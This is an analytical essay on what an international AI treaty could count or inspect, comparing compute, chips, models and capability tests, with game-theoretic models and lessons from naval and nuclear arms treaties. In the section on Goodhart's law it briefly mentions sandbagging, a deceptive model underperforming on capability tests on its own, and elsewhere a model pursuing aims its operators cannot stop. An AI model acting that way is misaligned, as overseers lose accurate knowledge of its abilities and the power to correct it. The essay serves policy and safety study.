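# Verifiability and Risk Relevance in Choosing What an AI Treaty Regulates

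## What an AI treaty can count and what it is meant to prevent

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), two or more states accept common rules on how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use AI systems. Most proposals concern the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models have uses in medicine, education and research, but they could also help someone plan a biological attack or break into computer networks. Some researchers also expect that developers will struggle to control much more capable models.

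Any AI treaty needs a treaty object, the thing it counts, limits or inspects. The five main candidates are AI chips, the facilities that hold them, the training runs carried out there, the resulting models, and the capabilities of those models. Inspectors can count chips and facilities, but the count gives only a rough idea of the danger. Capabilities are much more closely related to the danger, but a state will struggle to measure them in another state's models.

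A limit on chips or computing power therefore works through a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates the problem of verifying that a state complies with a limit from the problem of showing that the limit prevents harm. Even if a state could prove that it trained a model with fewer than some fixed number of operations, someone would still have to show that staying below that number prevents the harm.

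### From chip to harm

Tracing a single model from its hardware to the damage it might do is the easiest way to see the gap between what inspectors can count and what a treaty should prevent.

The first things an AI treaty can count are specialised processors, for which Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference. Few firms can make them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an inspector at a chip factory could set an upper limit on output by counting the lithography machines and measuring the floor area. The inspector could later read the identifier on each chip and compare it with a declared inventory.

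Chips differ considerably in computing power, so counting them without adjustment is misleading. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit performance by that of an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of TPUs shipped had risen by about 65% in a quarter while their total computing power doubled, so a treaty that counted chips would have understated the growth.

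Even with an exact count of chips, inspectors still need to find out where the chips go and whether anyone connects them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. They can see this at the next link, the data centre, where capacity is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip or cluster can perform each second. Satellites can detect the building and its heat, the electricity supply gives a rough check on its size, and inspectors inside can add up the installed FLOP/s. The largest sites are industrial in scale, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million AI chips and require 9 gigawatts of power. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would move all but small clusters into declared facilities,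 where inspectors could confirm that the chips are present and what they are doing.

A supercomputer's location and hardware reveal little about what it is used for. According to *Newsletter #183* from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, the Alps supercomputer in Lugano hosts the Swiss weather service's prediction model and serves climate researchers in Zurich. The same machine has also trained a language model with 70 billion parameters. Neither a satellite photograph nor an inventory of its chips would show which job it was doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), explains that general-purpose hardware can carry out almost any calculation, so its presence is weak evidence of what its owner intends.

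The next link is the training run, in which developers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. FLOP without the "/s" means a single arithmetic operation, and a run's training compute is the total number of these operations. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts them as two. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on a rule, or their totals for the same run could differ by a factor of two.

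*FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a weather model whose first training stage used 1,024 H100 chips for 78 hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time gives a maximum of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the real figure will be lower because clusters never run at their theoretical peak. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a total the same 1,024 chips could in principle have reached after almost four months at peak speed. An inspector visiting on any one day would have seen the same hardware whether the cluster was training a weather model or a model that could help with cyberattacks.

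To detect the difference, inspectors need records of the run itself. They could estimate total operations from energy use, though Wasil and colleagues think such coarse readings may reveal only large violations. They could also check the developer's training records and, if the chips keep them, activity logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. But developers can split one run across several data centres, so one site's records may cover only part of it. Equal amounts of compute also do not produce equally capable models, because data and methods matter too. As methods improve, the compute needed for a given ability falls from year to year, which is known as algorithmic progress.

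The main training run produces a model, but the model is rarely finished at that point. In post-training, developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning. They or others then run the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing at this stage. Harack and colleagues note that this change could matter for regulation, since a figure for the original run then covers less of the compute behind a given result. An inspector with access could examine the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and the record of how they were produced, but this would not settle what the model can do. The UN board notes that methods for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove its properties to another party, and that developers themselves have trouble verifying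 many of those properties.

Someone has to test a model to find out its capabilities, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. A state that wants its model to look harmless has a strong incentive to make little effort or to hide what the model can do.

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would be an imperfect measure of harm, although a much better one than the number of chips in a data centre. Harack and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity professional testing a company's defences, whose request can be word for word the same as a criminal's. The consequences depend on who is asking and how well the target is defended. A model can also cause harm without an ill-intentioned user, if it pursues something that its operators did not ask for and cannot stop.

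### Why a rival state is harder to check than a firm

Governments already collect information about AI from companies at home. The UN board cites rules in the European Union, the United States and China under which developers report on their own systems, but says outside checks are still needed. A domestic regulator can legally demand documents and fine a company that lies, but nobody has that authority over great powers.

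*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state may spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and potentially billions more on defeating the inspections. Studies of verification borrow two terms from computer security: the Prover is the state trying to show its compliance, and the Verifier is the state or institution that checks. Harack and colleagues assume a Prover that follows the rules only so far as it expects to be caught otherwise, and so looks for the weakest point in the checks. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a system of checks roughly as good as its worst part, so that flawless logs from declared data centres are of little use if an undeclared one can go unnoticed.

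Undeclared sites are harder to verify than declared ones, because the Verifier has to establish that something does not exist. No single demonstration can show that a state lacks a capability, or that no team anywhere on its territory is working on it. This is somewhat easier with chips, which is a real argument for regulating them. Their number is finite, so the more of a country's chips inspectors can account for in permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. Secret chip production would make this count unreliable, though Harack and colleagues observe that money and engineers spent on known production are not available for hidden production.

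The other obstacle is secrecy, which affects honest states as well. The information a Verifier needs to confirm compliance may also be useful to it as an adversary. Model weights and training methods have great commercial value, and a military that depends on AI will not want a rival to know where all its chips are. Arms control specialists call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime.

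The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a Prover who knows the questions beforehand can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes but defeats the test's purpose. Similarly, an intelligence service that discovers a breach may keep quiet about it because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

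Cryptographic methods may ease some of this by letting a Verifier learn the result of a test without seeing the model. They have already worked in a small pilot, but Harack would not rely on the present versions against a determined effort by the United States or China.

### Two scales

It helps to distinguish two properties of the object a treaty regulates. Verifiability is how reliably one state can tell whether another is keeping to a rule, even if the other wants to hide a breach. Risk relevance is how closely the object tracks the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. An object can score well on one and badly on the other. The UN board's five reasons for choosing compute illustrate the distinction. Only one, that frontier AI cannot do without compute, concerns what a model can do. The other four concern ease of control: compute is detectable, excludable (it can be denied to someone),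 quantifiable and concentrated in few hands.

| Treaty object | What inspectors would check | Verifiability | Risk relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, location | High if declared, lower if hidden | Low |
| Facilities | Size, power supply, installed FLOP/s | High for large sites | Low to medium |
| Training runs | Total FLOP, data, code | Medium | Medium |
| Models | Weights, training history, copies | Low to medium | Medium to high |
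| Capabilities | Test results | Low | High |

These ratings are a first approximation. Statistics on how closely compute follows capability could change the upper rows' ratings in the last column, and better inspection technology could raise the lower rows' verifiability ratings. Some ratings also combine cases that differ. For example, capabilities rate low on verifiability because a treaty would usually require states to prove that they lack a capability. An agreement to share a model of a promised quality would require proof that a capability exists, which is much easier.

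A rule that scores low on risk relevance can still have advantages. Harack and colleagues favour rules on the early stages of AI production, partly because nobody yet knows how powerful AI will be militarily or economically. They compare this approach to bargaining over coal and steel instead of tanks. A rule aimed at one feared capability could miss the one that turns out to matter, whereas a limit on the inputs they share would slow both. This seems right if dangerous systems continue to need large amounts of those inputs. Harack and colleagues also concede that controls this early in the process are too blunt for some purposes. A rule on how developers build a model, for example, cannot separate lawful from criminal use of it.

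### Two ways a proxy goes wrong

A proxy can fail even when every state keeps the rule and every inspection works. The failure takes two forms.

A dangerous project can fall below the limit. According to Harack and colleagues, creating one of the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, but once a developer has published such a model, others can make small changes to it on ordinary hardware for a few thousand dollars. A group that retrained a published model on weapons data in this way would go undetected under a treaty that counts large training runs.

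The opposite error is to catch a harmless project, as American export controls on advanced AI chips do. The controls target military use but apply to whole countries, more than a dozen when Baker and colleagues wrote, so they also keep chips from people with benign plans. Baker and colleagues argue that with better checks on how buyers use the chips, the United States could pursue its security aims without such sweeping bans. Changing the numerical limit alone would not achieve this, because a lower limit covers more weather models as well as more small dangerous projects.

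## Theory: why easy measurement and closeness to risk pull apart

If changing the number does not separate dangerous projects from harmless ones, a treaty could limit a different quantity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as likelihood and severity. It might, for instance, forbid a system from adding more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage.

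Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has a short record of incidents, so analysts must rely on modelling and expert judgement, and they can easily overlook a whole route to harm.

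For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds for now. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then writes a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to deaths or damage, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without extra safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Training compute is useful earlier, as an easy way to pick out the models worth testing.

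Two states would find a risk threshold even harder to use than a single regulator does. Across industries and countries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so the negotiators could start 100,000-fold apart. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds reward artificially low estimates. A regulator could counter this by making companies use outside assessors, each of whom estimates a single step of an attack, but nobody can impose that on a great power. Estimating the risk of a terrorist attack also takes intelligence about the terrorists, which a government is unlikely to share with a rival.

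### The features of a good metric

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judge metrics by six features, comparing training compute with capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and with effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the algorithmic progress made since some reference model.

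| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely | As well as the performance measure behind it |
| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to circumvent | Yes, with fixed methods | No | Depends on the performance measure |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No, and forecasts are unreliable | No, and forecasts are unreliable |
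| Outsiders can verify it | Yes, without seeing trade secrets | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Tracks development cost | Directly | Closely | Closely |

Compute does best on every criterion except how closely it tracks risk. Training compute correlates imperfectly with loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each link weakens the overall relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that each correlation is 0.8 and each quantity depends only on the one before it, plus unrelated noise. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In a simple linear model, capabilities would account for 64% of the variation in risk and compute for only about 26%.

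Heim and Koessler have domestic regulation in mind, and some of compute's advantages shrink when the party under inspection is a state. They expect cloud companies to confirm how much computing power a developer has used without seeing its code or data. This gives a domestic regulator a source independent of the developer. Under a treaty, the data centre may belong to a state company or the army, so foreign inspectors would have to confirm the usage themselves.

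Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, ten times that of a run of 10²⁵, so a high domestic threshold spares start-ups and universities. The cost also helps a treaty, because inspectors have fewer places to watch when only a few organisations can afford a large run. That benefit shrinks as AI chips' performance per dollar rises, which was doubling about every 2.1 years at the time of their paper.

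Another piece of their advice, written in the summer of 2024 before reasoning models spread, is now outdated. They recommend counting only the compute used in the first large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They already knew that improvements after the main run could be worth as much as multiplying its compute by 5 to 20, but expected regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold, or to leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

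Researchers disagree about which quantities are easier to verify. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, point out that thresholds inevitably centre on what people can measure, even where nobody can fully measure the risk. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on cost, on the model's test results, and on its impact (such as its number of users). They argue that a regulator should start from its purpose, then consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They almost reverse Heim and Koessler's view on this last point, arguing that outsiders may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, whereas confirming training compute may require monitoring the developer's machines.

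The two views probably fit different situations. Anyone with access to a model on the market can repeat a test, while its training happened months earlier and left little for the public to examine. Outsiders can't test a model that a state keeps secret, but its data centre still draws power and gives off heat. Treaty inspectors would worry mostly about secret models, so Heim and Koessler's ranking seems the better guide for them. Bommasani and colleagues also cite New York's experience that widespread "null compliance" can defeat an AI rule's purpose when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. States that assess their own models could exempt themselves in the same way.

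Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes the conflict as a choice between predictive validity, meaning how well a metric forecasts risk, and ease of measurement. His example is usage statistics gathered after a model's release, which may predict risk well but are difficult to collect. Between states, tests can also reveal secrets, so testing a military model might be unacceptable even if it took only an afternoon.

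### Compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler propose handling this conflict by using the two kinds of metric in sequence. A compute threshold identifies the models that could be dangerous, and capability tests then determine what the developer must do about them. Cruder metrics should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a company to notify the government, run tests and guard the model against theft, but these precautions could be relaxed if the model proves harmless.

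The US Environmental Protection Agency works in a similar way. In an ecological risk assessment, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likewise treats a compute threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and proposes pairing it with a procedure for updating the threshold.

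A treaty that caps training compute departs from this advice because it attaches the most drastic consequence, a ban, to the crudest metric. Koessler and colleagues say that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Supporters of a cap could reply that the advice assumes a regulator who can order the follow-up tests. If a rival state will not allow those tests, only the compute filter remains. Heim and Koessler also make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced actors, and a treaty between great powers fits that description.

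### What happens when a proxy becomes a rule

Goodhart's law is a general reason to think that regulating a proxy can weaken its link to the risk, which has so far been treated as fixed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. A central bank may find that the quantity of money and total spending have moved together for years, but when it restricts that quantity, banks and borrowers find other forms of credit and the relationship no longer holds.

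Most of the evidence linking compute to capability comes from developers who had little reason to keep their compute low. Under a treaty, every project near the compute limit would have a reason to keep it low. Goodhart's law predicts that models trained just below the limit would be more capable than past models trained with the same compute, so estimates based on past models would understate the danger in the range where cheating is most attractive.

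The law is an even greater problem for capability tests. Heim and Koessler explain that a company could choose favourable tests, or design a model that does badly on a benchmark while keeping the ability it is supposed to measure. Deliberate underperformance is known as sandbagging, and a deceptive model might do it without its developer's involvement. Compute is harder to game because, with fixed methods, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as the natural progress of the field, not as circumvention. This distinction would be hard to maintain under a treaty, because a cap on compute gives developers much more reason to find methods that need less.

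Economists have a more precise account of where the effort goes. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employer whose worker has two tasks. The employer can measure the results of one task but not of the other. Teaching is the usual example, with test scores as the measurable part and curiosity or judgement as the rest. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measurable one draws effort away from the other. In the case where the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best strength of the bonus, β₁, is:

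β₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes the other more burdensome. ρ is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. If C₁₂ is zero, the best bonus does not depend on the unmeasured task, and the employer should reward what is measurable. As C₁₂ or B₂ grows, the best bonus shrinks. It can fall to zero, and the employer then does better to pay a flat wage even though a good measure exists.

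In a treaty, the measurable task is restraint in training compute, and the unmeasured task is restraint in everything else that makes models more capable, including algorithms, post-training and the retraining of published models. A state that gives up large training runs will find it harder to hold back on algorithms, because they are its remaining way to keep up. C₁₂ is then positive, and a tougher rule on compute reduces restraint elsewhere. The treaty's drafters should either cover some of the alternatives or expect less from the compute cap.

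In the model, this worry is misplaced if a compute cap also restrains algorithmic research. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap could leave them too little for their experiments. In that case C₁₂ is negative and the formula favours a strict rule. Whether compute and algorithmic research are substitutes or complements is therefore a central question for any compute treaty, and it cannot be answered from Goodhart's law alone. Treaty parties also differ in an important way from Holmström and Milgrom's worker, who neglects a task but does not forge the measurements.

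If an inspectorate is judged by how many chips it counts, it will spend its budget on counting chips, even when searching for undeclared sites would be more useful.

### A worked example

A simple calculation puts risk relevance and verifiability on the same scale. Let r be the share of dangerous projects that a rule covers, and let d be the share of those projects that inspectors catch. The rule then stops a share r × d of all dangerous projects. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are 100 dangerous projects in the world.

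| Rule | Dangerous projects covered | Share of those caught | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Capability alone | 95 | 30% | 28.5 |
| Compute filter, then a capability test | 70 | 90% × 60% = 54% | 37.8 |

A rule on compute misses 30 projects because they need too little compute for it to cover them, but it still stops more than twice as many projects as a rule on capability. For the capability rule to stop as many, inspectors would have to catch about 66% of the projects it covers.

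In the last row, inspectors use compute to find large projects and then test the models inside the monitored sites. The test succeeds 60% of the time, twice the rate for capability alone, because the inspectors have proper access. This combined rule stops more dangerous projects than the capability rule but fewer than compute alone, since some dangerous models pass the test and go ahead. A better test cannot catch projects that the compute filter missed. If s is the test's success rate, the combined rule stops r × d × s, which cannot exceed r × d. Even a perfect test would therefore only raise the total to 63, the same as compute alone.

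The test allows more harmless projects to go ahead. Suppose 200 harmless projects are also above the compute limit and inspectors find 90% of them. A plain ban would stop 180. If the test wrongly flags one harmless project in ten, the combined rule would stop only 18, sparing 162 harmless projects but letting through 25.2 additional dangerous ones. The test is worth having if letting a dangerous project through does less than about 6.4 times as much damage as stopping a harmless one. That may well be true when the danger is fraud or minor cyberattacks, but it is surely not true for a pandemic, where the plain ban is better.

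A second check can catch what the filter missed only if it measures something different. Suppose a project is stopped if either the compute rule or the capability rule catches it. If the two rules fail independently, about 26% of dangerous projects escape both (0.37 × 0.715), so together the rules stop about 74 of every 100. They also stop every harmless project that either rule catches. In practice, the failures would probably not be independent, since a state that hides a data centre will hide its models as well.

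The calculation also shows how a proxy can get worse without anyone noticing. If better algorithms reduced the compute rule's coverage from 70% to 40%, the rule would stop only 36 projects. Inspectors would still catch 90% of the projects covered, so their annual reports would look as good as before.

### Gan's model of a pause

Multiplying r by d leaves out deterrence and time. A state may comply because it fears being caught, and catching a violation is useful only if the other states still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of two rival countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research.

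One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If both countries pause, their capabilities stay fixed, but their installed compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that began a secret project at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months, one that began in month 12 would take 8.6 months, and one that began in month 24 would take 5.7. The leader's time to respond therefore falls by about half over two years, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

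Gan then asks whether a country would gain by cheating. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country secretly advances while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These numbers come from assumed values for survival and strategic control, assumed development costs, and a chance of catastrophe of 10% under cooperation, 20% if one country advances and 40% in a race. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race, so a cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

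That chance equals 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the monitoring effort, measured in expected findings per month, and w is the length in months of the response window, the time left to act on a secret advance. Deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383, so monitoring has to intensify as the window shrinks. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating is still possible, but it would lower the countries' payoffs by more than the agreement raises them.

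| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Two months needed to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
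| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, even without the safety research. The 31.8 months in that row mark the end of the period the model covers, not a collapse in cooperation. By then, the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

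These dates are not forecasts. Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and that the monitoring cost is illustrative. The game has no false alarms, and its monitoring cost leaves out the secrets that inspections reveal, which may be the largest drawback of monitoring. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, but in Gan's simulation a leader that does nothing until the scheduled restart still reaches the model's end point first, in month 39.6. If a race carries the 80% chance of catastrophe found in Gan's main simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. In that case, the game supports cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

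The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it matters for choosing what a treaty regulates. A pause that restricts only capability research lets chips accumulate, which shortens the time to respond. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time falls only because its research capacity grows, so freezing installed compute would keep that time from falling further. A limit on chips can therefore be worth having even if the number of chips is a poor measure of how dangerous today's models are.

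Weak verification may also achieve more in this model than in the worked example, where a 30% chance of catching a project stopped 30% of projects. If a government values the agreement and fears the response, a detection chance of about 32% could be enough to deter it from trying at all. This is much less reassuring if the government misjudges its chances or wants the breakthrough more than Gan assumes, because an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time at that level of monitoring.

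### Is the trade-off necessary?

Part of the conflict comes from what the metrics measure. Chips are easier to track than models because each chip is a physical object in one place, while anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it. A model's abilities are also hard to rule out, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a different prompt. Better tests will reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

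But ease of measurement doesn't have to come at the expense of relevance, and some metrics are poor on both counts. Developers can add weights to a model without making it more capable, or prune them without making it much weaker. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset, which is at best an indirect sign of danger. Policymakers soon lose interest in metrics like these, and a metric that was excellent on both counts would have ended the debate. The metrics still under discussion have one strength and one weakness, which makes the trade-off look stricter than it is.

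Much of the present gap also exists because the methods are new. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the first paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities was about a year old, researchers disagreed about what a good test was, and there was no mature group of independent testers. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to play a larger part as estimates become more reliable. Bommasani suggests that thresholds combining compute with test results may improve on today's metrics without being worse in any respect. If he is right, current rules could be made more relevant to risk without becoming harder to verify.

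This progress would help a treaty more slowly than it would help a domestic regulator. Companies that want to know what their models can do will help testers, but a state that wants to hide what its models can do will use the same research to make them fail tests convincingly. Cryptographic checks would allow testing while keeping the model secret, but they would not show whether the testers had brought out everything the model can do.

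Capability rules could nevertheless become the better choice after only a modest improvement in testing, if algorithmic progress made compute rules much less effective. In the worked example, inspectors had to catch 66% of the projects covered by a capability rule for it to match a compute rule that covered 70 of the 100 dangerous projects. If algorithmic progress cut the compute rule's coverage to 40, inspectors would need to catch only 38%.

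## Historical cases: what past arms treaties counted

Governments have used proxies in arms control for a century, and the results show how Goodhart's law works between states. Some proxies remained good measures of what they stood for, but others became much worse ones within a decade, even though the parties kept to the rules. Negotiators usually took many years to fix them.

### Ship tonnage and gun calibre

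In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five powers limited their capital ships, the large battleships on which naval strength then seemed to depend. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. The treaty used tonnage and calibre as proxies for fighting power at sea. The parties also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage, and chose a "standard displacement" that excluded fuel.

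The treaty had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it didn't need them, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but was confident it would spot a large one.

The Washington Naval Treaty counted a warship as a capital ship only if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It did not limit how many smaller warships a navy could have, so navies built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The limits on aircraft carriers also began at 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below that.

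The same powers closed both gaps in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* extended the carrier rules to ships of 10,000 tons or less and barred guns above 6.1 inches on them. It also capped cruisers, with a separate limit for those with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan and the United States then used their allowance for cruisers with smaller guns to build very large ships with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. After leaving the treaty system, Japan refitted its ships of this type with 8-inch guns.

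Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with reducing spending on large warships for more than a decade, although other kinds of arming continued. The treaties ended because politics in Japan and Germany changed, and better inspections would not have prevented that.

### From launchers to warheads

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, reached in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. These launchers were silos on land and tubes on submarines, which satellites could count. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each country's own satellites and other monitoring tools were the only formal method of verification, because the Soviets refused inspections for fear of espionage. The number of launchers was a reasonable proxy for the number of warheads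 a country could deliver while most missiles could hit only one target.

The United States had already begun to deploy missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. These counted as 1,046 launchers under the agreement but carried about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles from the middle of the decade. The freeze allowed this, so inspectors who checked every silo perfectly would have found full compliance.

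The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) finally fixed this problem in 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. START I used attribution, meaning that every missile of a given type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type. Inspectors could then count the missiles of each type and multiply by the listed number. The two sides also exchanged data from missile test flights, which helped each check how many warheads a new type could release. But a half-empty missile counted the same as a full one, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead however many bombs it could carry.

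New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of attributing a set number to it. Each side declared what its missiles carried, and inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could put under soft covers to hide the design. This measured the danger better, but a bomber still counted as one warhead, and warheads in storage did not count.

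Counting warheads depended much more on cooperation than counting silos did. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American satellites could still find the silos, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried. An AI treaty based on model tests would face the same risk, which is a reason to keep a cruder limit on data centres alongside it.

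Treaties can also keep measures that no longer serve their original purpose. Baker reports that, according to the American chief negotiator, New START no longer needed the exchange of flight-test data for verification. The negotiators kept it because some senators remembered it as central to START I's success.

### Fissile material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple.

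Inspectors work with a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of the material needed for one weapon. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb needs only between an eighth and a half of these amounts. States report what they hold at each site, and inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The aim is to discover that material has been taken before the state could finish a weapon.

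The IAEA combines rough measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few, instead of measuring everything precisely. In a hypothetical store of 1,000 containers, a state could steal 8 kilograms of plutonium by taking 80 grams from each of 100. An inspector who tests 22 containers at random with sensitive instruments has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that is short. If the state instead took 2 kilograms from each of four containers, the inspector would have to check about 440 for the same chance, but a quick weighing of each would be enough to detect the loss. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

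Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought few countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone.

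After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges, and inspectors can visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice and take samples. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished assessing whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

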